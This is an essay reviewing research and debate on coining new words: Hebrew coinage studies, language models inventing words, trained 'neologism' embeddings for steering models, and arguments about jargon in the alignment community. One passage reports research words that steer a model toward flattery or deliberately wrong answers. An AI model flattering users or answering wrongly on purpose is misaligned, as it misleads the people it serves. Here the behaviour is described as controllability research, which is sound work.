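The Academy of the Hebrew Language offers a better test. Its committees of scholars have coined replacements for foreign words for decades, so if practice and shared methods help, its words should be better than a beginner's. *Coming to Terms* (Moran Mizrahi, Yardeni Seelig and Shahaf, 2020), a study of automatic coining, included this comparison. Four student volunteers suggested Hebrew replacements for 20 foreign words for which the Academy had considered its own. Then 177 Hebrew speakers rated the students' and the Academy's words without being told where they came from. On a measure that combined suitability, likability and creativity, the Academy's best word beat the students' best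 for 14 of the 20.

This result only weakly favours the craft. If the two groups were equally good, the Academy would still win 14 or more about 6 percent of the time. The students also had only two minutes for each word, while the Academy's committees had discussed theirs at length. And the students' best word was the more creative of the two slightly more often than the Academy's was.

### Coining with a machine's help

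Mizrahi and colleagues were mainly testing a program called Eliezer Bot-Yehuda, named after Eliezer Ben-Yehuda, who led the revival of spoken Hebrew. Hebrew suits automatic coining because speakers form most words by fitting a root, usually three consonants, into a pattern of vowels and other letters. The root for singing, z-m-r, gives "zamar", a singer, and "tizmoret", an orchestra. Many patterns also suggest a kind of thing, such as a profession or a tool.

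The program came three years before Benson-Tilsen's proposal and follows much the same steps. Given an English word, it picks out the most distinctive words in its dictionary definitions, translates them into Hebrew and extracts their roots. It finds likely patterns from Hebrew words for similar things. It then combines roots with patterns, corrects the spelling and sound, and keeps the results that look most like Hebrew. For "palette", it put the root for colour into a pattern for instruments and produced "matsbe'a". It also makes compounds and blends.

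Raters comparing pairs of words rated the program's suggestion above the Academy's 35 to 40 percent of the time, depending on the measure. The program was better at finding meanings than at accounting for how people would react to them. For "deodorant", it combined "thwart" with "sweat", which was accurate but put people off.

After seeing the program's suggestions, the students had one more minute to think. For 7 of the 20 words, they then suggested something that scored higher on the combined measure than any of their earlier suggestions. For "guardhouse", they took a rare root from the program and put it into a better pattern, used for places, to make "zkifiyah", which beat the Academy's own suggestions. No comparison group got the extra minute without the program. The researchers also counted the best word from either round, so a student's score could not fall. Even so, "guardhouse" is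 a clear example of the help that Benson-Tilsen hopes people will give one another, where one person supplies a root and another sees how to use it.

Benson-Tilsen used ChatGPT in much the same way in 2023. He wanted a replacement for "tools for thinking", and after some back and forth ChatGPT offered the Greek verb "paratithemi", to place beside. He recognised it as a relative of the verb behind "synthesis" and made "parathesizers", meaning things that put ideas side by side. ChatGPT also suggested "rimdale" and "upspark", his word for a thought that flies off and is lost during intense thinking. He warns that using ChatGPT this way "takes some wrangling" and that the user must supply the taste.

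Models have since become much better at putting words together. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) notes in a footnote that it is now easy to get a model to build plausible jargon from Greek, Latin, French or Germanic roots. In *A Comparative Approach to Assessing Linguistic Creativity*, Dinu, Florescu and Resceanu (2025) gave 24 students and 24 language models the same test of inventing words and metaphors. The models scored slightly higher, 0.52 against 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the students were not native speakers of English, and the scoring tool was based on a language model and rewarded originality and detail more than usefulness. *How do Language Models Generate Slang* (2025) found that people's coinages were more playful, while GPT-4o's were built from parts that fit the word's meaning more closely.

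*KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026) tested 21 models on recently coined Korean words. For each word that a model could not define when it saw the word alone, the test gave the model the pieces people had made it from and asked it to build the word. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, built exactly the same word as people 16 percent of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so 63 percent of the time. In another test, four copies of a model played members of an online community that had needed a word, but were not told to coin one. The copies of GPT-5.6 Sol settled on a shared name every time, and in 47 percent of simulations that name was the word people had coined.

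So models can now do much of the fourth and fifth steps of the procedure, and a researcher who doesn't know Greek no longer needs someone like Whewell for them. But these tests give little evidence about the first step, because the experimenters had already chosen the ideas, and people had already found most of them worth naming. Faraday's hardest problem was deciding what his words must not imply, and he could explain that to Whewell only because he understood the experiments.

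### New words for talking to language models

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, researchers at Google DeepMind, also argue for deliberately coining words in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), independently of Benson-Tilsen's essay and for a different purpose. Their premise is that people and AI systems divide up the world differently. Even when a model seems to share one of our concepts, such as that of a good answer, its concept probably differs from ours, and using our word for it hides the difference. They therefore want new words both for human concepts that models lack and for machine concepts that people lack.

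Their answer to the objection that existing words are enough is similar to Benson-Tilsen's. A long description may always be possible, they say, but people who had to describe a house every time they mentioned one would find it hard to form "houseboat" or "courthouse". They also think a useful word has to be general enough to come up often and specific enough to tell the listener something.

A language model represents each word or part of a word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The researchers create a word by adding a new embedding to the model, not by combining morphemes. They put the word into requests such as "Give me a ___ answer", and pair each request with one answer that shows the intended concept and another that does not. Training makes the model more likely to give the first kind of answer. It adjusts only the new embedding, so the model behaves as before when the word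 isn't used.

In an early experiment, they taught a model a word for variety. When they repeatedly asked the original model to guess a number from 1 to 9, it nearly always said 5 or 7, so 100 guesses had only about a 20 percent chance of including a randomly chosen target. When the request included the new word, the guesses varied much more.

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on seven simple concepts, including short answers, flattery and deliberately wrong answers. It measured how far each word moved the model from its usual behaviour toward the behaviour in the training examples. On average, the words covered 92 percent of the distance. The exception was the word for long answers, which covered only 36 percent.

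The researchers also asked the model what its new words meant. It gave "lack" as one synonym for a word it had learned from single-sentence answers. When they asked the model for "a lack answer", the average length of its answers fell from 43 sentences to 16. The same request shortened the answers of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different model, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. They call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that affects models in a way that makes little sense to people. The result supports their warning against assuming that a model uses words as people do.

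The other results are less favourable to new words, which offer little advantage when a sentence of English already expresses the idea. The researchers had a stronger model turn the first model's explanations into ordinary English instructions, and these covered 83 percent of the distance, nearly as much as the new words. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, found something similar with another model. Their word for short answers did about as well as a plain instruction, and their word for answers suited to children did worse.

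It helped more with an idea that is hard to put into English. Hewitt and colleagues trained a word for answers that a stronger model would assign a higher probability. The smaller model produced such answers 28 percent of the time with five examples in the request and no new word, and 67 percent of the time with the new word. This is the closest these experiments come to Benson-Tilsen's claim that new words matter most where existing language is inadequate.

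But the resemblance is limited, because a trained word works through its embedding and its spelling hardly matters, whereas people need a form they can pronounce and remember. Later work has mostly used such words to control models. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) uses them to add skills that a model can combine, and *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) uses one during training to limit unwanted behaviour. When Park and colleagues asked their model to describe the answers suited to children, it sometimes invented words, including "Mutexpoitary" and "Poornessily". It defined the second as "making things simple and easy to understand for everyone". The researchers suspect that it was garbling the word they had taught it.

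## What new words do to communication

A new word can help the person who coined it and still make things harder for everyone who has to learn it. The philosopher Amanda Askell describes the drawbacks of new terms in *Against jargon* (2017), but she accepts that some are worth having. "Gold" is easier to say than "that sparkly yellow stuff", and economists can build on an idea more easily once it has a name. She reserves "jargon" for a term that does more harm than good in a particular context, so jargon is bad by definition and the only question is which terms count as jargon. Two lawyers can say "equitable relief" to each other without using jargon, but a politician who says it to voters may be using it.

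### Six costs

Askell counts six costs of a new term:

1. Newcomers have more to learn before they can take part. She allows an exception for a group's central ideas, because a name shows newcomers that there is something to learn.
2. Outsiders can feel shut out, or find the group weird, especially when members use its terms to show that they belong.
3. Two groups with different vocabularies find it harder to talk, and each may take the other's ignorance of its terms for incompetence.
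4. A name makes an idea feel definite and widely understood even when it is vague, so people talk past one another.
5. The coiner gains a kind of patent on an idea that people already had.
6. A name implies that an idea is important enough to need one, which gives some ideas more credit than they have earned.

To illustrate the fifth cost, she invents the word "glopping" for debating an issue while one participant is emotional or defensive. "Avoid glopping" makes old advice sound new, and people would soon hesitate to give the plain advice without mentioning glopping.

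Several of these drawbacks benefit the people who coin terms. A new term can earn them credit, hide how vague their idea is and mark them as insiders. Askell wants them to check first that the idea is useful enough, and takes long enough to explain, to deserve a term, and that other people will build on it. They should also define it in plain English, admit any vagueness that remains, keep the name as close as possible to an ordinary description, and consider whether it will cause trouble when the group talks to a wider audience. Anyone about to use an existing term should check that all the listeners know it, that it is precise enough, and that plainer words wouldn't do.

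Benson-Tilsen's own test, whether a sentence needs the word, covers little more than the first of Askell's questions. It measures how the word helps the speaker, while most of the questions are about the difficulty a new word causes listeners.

### Complaints on LessWrong

One reader of Duncan Sabien's essay in favour of new terms objected that he had considered only the drawbacks for a person deciding whether to use a word. The reader argued that when a whole forum adopts a word, members who find it useless must learn it anyway or lose track of the conversation, and newcomers become a little more likely to dismiss the forum as "weirdos with their own jargon". The reader conceded that this might sometimes be useful, since people who won't learn a few terms may have little to contribute. Sabien agreed about the drawbacks and said they were why he had introduced some of his terms so apologetically.

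Another complaint is that LessWrong renames things that already have names, which forces outsiders to translate. When asked for examples, a critic matched terms from the site's wiki with ordinary ones, such as "ugh field" with "aversion" and "luminosity" with "self-awareness". The complaint was fair about some terms, but even this careful critic wrongly matched "fully general counterargument" with "reductio ad absurdum". A reductio shows that a particular claim leads to something absurd, whereas a fully general counterargument can be used against any claim.

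An established term can also make it harder to name related ideas. On LessWrong, "goodhart" refers to what goes wrong when people pursue a measure instead of what it was meant to measure. One commenter thought the word had come to cover a very diverse group of mistakes. Anyone who tries to name one of them separately has to persuade people who feel that the existing term already includes it as a special case. This is an awkward problem for Benson-Tilsen because it affects the next person who needs a word.

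### In defence of jargon

Rob Wiblin, a prominent member of the effective altruism movement, urged its members to use common language, especially with outsiders. The LessWrong developer jimrandomh agreed that writers with time to edit should cut terms their audience won't understand. But he argued that people usually write and think at the same time and are not good at switching between vocabularies, so if they gave up a term in public, they would lose it in private too. He thought more jargon was "load-bearing" than people realised.

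One of Benson-Tilsen's examples is "updated". Someone who raises their estimate of a claim's probability from 10 to 20 percent has not exactly "changed their mind", because they still think the claim is unlikely. "Updated" is more accurate, and it lets them say that their estimate has risen without committing to a new figure. Another example is "credence", which means how strongly a particular person believes something. The plainer "estimate of the probability" suggests that there is one correct probability for people to argue about.

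These terms seem worth using despite their drawbacks, but neither is an invented word. "Updated" is an everyday verb with a special use, and "credence" is centuries old. "Updated" also fits badly with Askell's demand for precision, since jimrandomh values it partly for being imprecise. More broadly, he claims that people who replace "steelmanning" with "giving the best defense of a position" will less often notice that they could do it. This is much the same as Sabien's claim about losing distinctions, and jimrandomh offers no evidence for it beyond his own experience.

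Another LessWrong post, *acronyms ftw*, prompted a dispute about how much a group should care about outsiders. The post recommends internet shorthand such as "icymi" ("in case you missed it") and enthusiasm as the default response to a proposed word. Its writer imagined a website where people could promise to use a new term if enough others promised too. A critic wanted the default to be suspicion, arguing that coiners have more to gain from opaque terms, which separate insiders from pretenders, than from clear ones. They added that the heaviest users of acronyms are bureaucracies like the Pentagon, where even insiders can't keep up.

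The writer replied that a group could welcome suggested words and still adopt very few, and that having more to choose from would improve the ones it adopted. The writer accepted that a group trying to reach many people should be wary of jargon, but cared more about how fast this group progressed. The critic answered that, in their experience, many new terms mean that a field has become insular and stopped progressing, though neither of them had any data. The choice between making progress and reaching more people is also less clear in alignment than the writer suggests, because the field depends on people who know machine learning, mathematics or philosophy and may never have read LessWrong.

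Benson-Tilsen's view is closer to that of the post's writer. He answers the complaint that there are too many words by saying that unneeded ones "can just go unused". He concedes that jargon can push newcomers away, but expects anyone seriously trying to enter a subject to learn the words it needs. That is probably true of people who have decided to enter the subject, but less true of a statistician who has no wish to do so and might have recognised the problem from one readable page.

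Benson-Tilsen is more troubled by an objection he credits to Yulia Ponomarenko. Newcomers feel pressure to talk like everyone else, so they may adopt a word without understanding it. They won't notice, because they can already use it in the same sentences as everyone else. He calls this "worrisome" and hopes newcomers will feel free to admit that they don't understand. He also recommends translating words back into concrete examples. This is good advice, but it relies on newcomers, who find it hardest to admit confusion.

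He also describes the opposite problem, in which people with different private words for the same thing refuse to treat the words as equivalent because each wants to keep their own understanding of it. He doesn't know what to do about this. The problem could get worse if his proposal succeeded, since people who are good at coining words have less need of anyone else's.

### Plain names and strange ones

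Askell prefers "emotionally charged debating" to "glopping" because the phrase, though longer, gives roughly the right impression to someone who has never met the term. Malcolm Ocean recommends nearly the opposite in *The Pink Sparkly Ball Thing (Use unique, non-obvious terms for nuanced concepts)* (2016). Among his favourite names are "System 1" and "System 2", which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman used for fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. If Kahneman had called them "emotional" and "rational" cognition, Ocean says, people who half remembered the theory would have thought that contrast was all there was to it. People who had never heard of the theory would have assumed that they already understood it, whereas they can tell that they don't know what "System 1" means.

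The title comes from Ocean's suggestion that friends keep some toys nearby and pick one up while discussing a new idea. They can later call the idea "the pink sparkly ball thing". Anyone who remembers the conversation will know what they mean, but other people will have no idea. Ocean isn't sure how widely this works, and asks readers for cases where it doesn't.

One reader compared "System 1" to a programmer naming a new data type "Object1", about the least memorable name possible, and preferred contractions. A friend had shortened the name of his theory, "Complex Patternism", to "Compat", which reminded people who knew the theory of its full name and suggested nothing to anyone else. The short name still worked after they found that the theory didn't need the patternism. Another reader warned that private words make a set of ideas harder to learn and to criticise, so that it starts to look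 like a cult. Ocean's approach also works best in conversation, where puzzled listeners can ask questions, while puzzled readers may just stop reading.

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, thinks familiar names have misled his field. In *Dreams of AI alignment* (2024), he quotes an old memo in which the computer scientist Drew McDermott mocked programmers for giving parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND". McDermott wrote that such a programmer assumes what he is supposed to show, and should instead call the part "G0034" and see whether he can still convince anyone that it carries out some of the process of understanding.

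Turner's list of suspect terms includes "agent", "optimal", "outer optimizer" and "reward". In reinforcement learning, a reward is a number that the training process uses to strengthen or weaken a model's behaviour. Turner thinks a trained model probably won't pursue reward, but the word makes it easy to assume that it will, because a reward is ordinarily something one receives and wants. He estimates that "word games" of this kind wasted about 3,000 hours of his life. He advises researchers to use longer and more exact phrases, at least in their own heads, and says that they will soon think of each phrase as a single idea.

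Turner also believes that much of the case for accidental catastrophe from AI depends on such games. Ryan Greenblatt, another alignment researcher, agreed that many of the terms mislead people but not that the case depends on them. They discussed Ajeya Cotra's argument about how training could produce a dangerous AI. Greenblatt said the argument would still stand if "reward" were replaced throughout with "thing that resulted in reinforcement". Turner thought that without the word there was less reason to single out the goals Cotra considers. Replacing the word is a good test of whether the reasoning needs its associations. Another reader wanted people to hold off criticising a term until somebody had reasoned badly with it. This reader used "expectation", for instance, to mean a weighted average and not a conscious anticipation, and didn't want to say so every time.

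One researcher had seen these confusions mainly among junior people. The researcher suspected that new recruits often hear the arguments from people only slightly less new, who shorten them until they rely largely on suggestive words. This sounds a lot like Ponomarenko's worry about newcomers who have the word but not the meaning, except that here everybody already knows the word.

Most of the terms on Turner's list are ordinary words with technical meanings, so his criticism barely applies to coinages like "glopping". Askell's first three drawbacks mostly affect people who know they don't understand a strange word. K. Eric Drexler, who argued that people could build things atom by atom, used terms such as "eutactic" and "machine phase", and one commenter thought they had contributed to his difficulties. An ordinary word borrowed as a technical term causes problems for people who think they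 understand it, including experts who use it every day. Askell's other three drawbacks can apply to both coined and borrowed words.

Turner's argument therefore gives some support to deliberate coining. Faraday gave up "pole" because it was familiar and misleading, and "anode" was neither. But Turner also lists "mesa objective", a coinage whose second half still suggests that a model has aims.

### What happens to readers

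*The growth of acronyms in the scientific literature* (Adrian Barnett and Zoe Doubleday, 2020) gives the best count of discarded terms, based on a search of 24 million titles and 18 million abstracts. Scientists used only 0.2 percent of the acronyms regularly, and 79 percent appeared fewer than ten times. Benson-Tilsen is right, then, that people stop using words they don't need, but readers had to deal with each of these acronyms first. Short names can also have several meanings, as with "UA", which has 18 in medicine. However, the count doesn't measure harm, and most acronyms abbreviate existing phrases, so they are only a rough guide to what happens to new words for new ideas.

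Research on citations is harder to interpret. Alejandro Martínez and Stefano Mammola (2021) found that papers about caves tended to get fewer citations when their titles and abstracts contained more specialised terms. *The relationship between manuscript title structure and success* reports a similar pattern in the journal *Functional Ecology*, where papers that named a species or genus in the title received 6.5 fewer citations on average. These are only correlations, and a paper about one species of beetle probably interests fewer people than a paper about insects in general, whatever its title. In contrast to both studies, *Ten Simple (Empirical) Rules for Writing Science* compared the style of abstracts with their citations in several disciplines and found that following half of the usual advice, including the advice to be brief and clear, was associated with significantly fewer citations.

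Experiments can show what jargon causes, because the researchers decide who reads it. For *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement* (2020), Hillary Shulman and colleagues had 650 members of the public read about self-driving cars, surgical robots and 3D bioprinting, either with jargon or in plain words. Jargon made the passages harder to process. It also made readers identify less with the scientific community, which in turn lowered their interest and their sense of having understood. The passages with jargon were still harder to process when readers could hover over a term to see its definition. In *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication* (2019), Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues also report that the difficulty made readers more resistant to the message.

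Shulman and Bullock (2020), in *Don't dumb it down*, tested 393 people during the pandemic. Jargon made passages about flood risk and federal emergency policy harder to process, but not passages about COVID-19. The difference seems to reflect motivation, which gives some support to Benson-Tilsen's view that people who really want to understand a subject will cope with its vocabulary.

Jargon can also impress people who don't understand it. Rogers and Shulman (2025), in *Scientific jargon can be 'satisfying' — but misleading*, describe nine experiments by Cruz and Lombrozo with nearly 6,700 participants. Participants rated explanations of scientific phenomena that were complete or circular, and written plainly or with jargon. Jargon made the explanations harder to understand but made the circular ones more satisfying, apparently because readers assumed that the unfamiliar terms filled the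 gap in the explanation. This is good evidence for two of the drawbacks Askell describes, that a term can make an idea's weakness harder to see and can lead people to give the idea too much credit. But the experiments all tested laypeople reading terms from established science, not a small group of researchers using words that one of them had just coined.

### Definitions on demand

LessWrong's developers have tried to make jargon easier for readers to follow without asking writers to give it up. When an author links a term to the site's wiki, readers can hover over the link to see a short definition. The author has to add the link, so jimrandomh hoped that readers would one day be able to suggest links, or that a bot would supply definitions.

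In November 2024 the team tried the second idea. As *JargonBot Beta Test* explains, whenever an established author saved a draft, the site used a language model to find terms that readers might not know, draft explanations and predict which were worth including. The author could approve or edit the results. An approved term appeared in grey the first time it was used, and readers could hover over it to see the explanation, labelled as written by a person, an AI or both. They could also choose to see unapproved explanations, after a warning that these were "AI slop". Some of the team were happy to ask a chatbot about unfamiliar words, but the developer who announced the feature thought there was a big difference between an action that takes five or ten seconds and one that takes less than a second, because the quicker one lets a reader go straight back to the sentence.

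Some of the first definitions were poor. In the demonstration, the definition of "Bayesian reinforcement learning" was an approach that combines Bayesian inference with reinforcement learning. The definition of "ultracontribution" was a mathematical object representing uncertainty over probability, and one reader complained that this told them what the thing was for but not what it was. Models have improved a lot since then, but better models wouldn't satisfy everyone who objected. One critic didn't want AI text on anyone's post without the author's knowledge and consent, because nobody stands behind what an AI writes. The developer offered to take responsibility personally, but the critic answered that this covered the feature as a whole and not each definition.

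Another reader pointed out that a definition in the author's own words can convey the intuition behind a term. This matters most for new words, because a model can learn an established term from thousands of examples, but the author may be the only person who knows what a week-old term means.

Shulman's experiment offered definitions in nearly the same way as LessWrong does, and the definitions didn't remove the difficulty. LessWrong's readers have chosen to read technical posts and may benefit more from definitions, though the announcement included no measurements.

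The team switched off automatic glossary generation after a commenter pointed out that people who keep private drafts on the site might not want an AI company to see them. The announcement now describes a "Generate Terms" button that authors press if they want a glossary.
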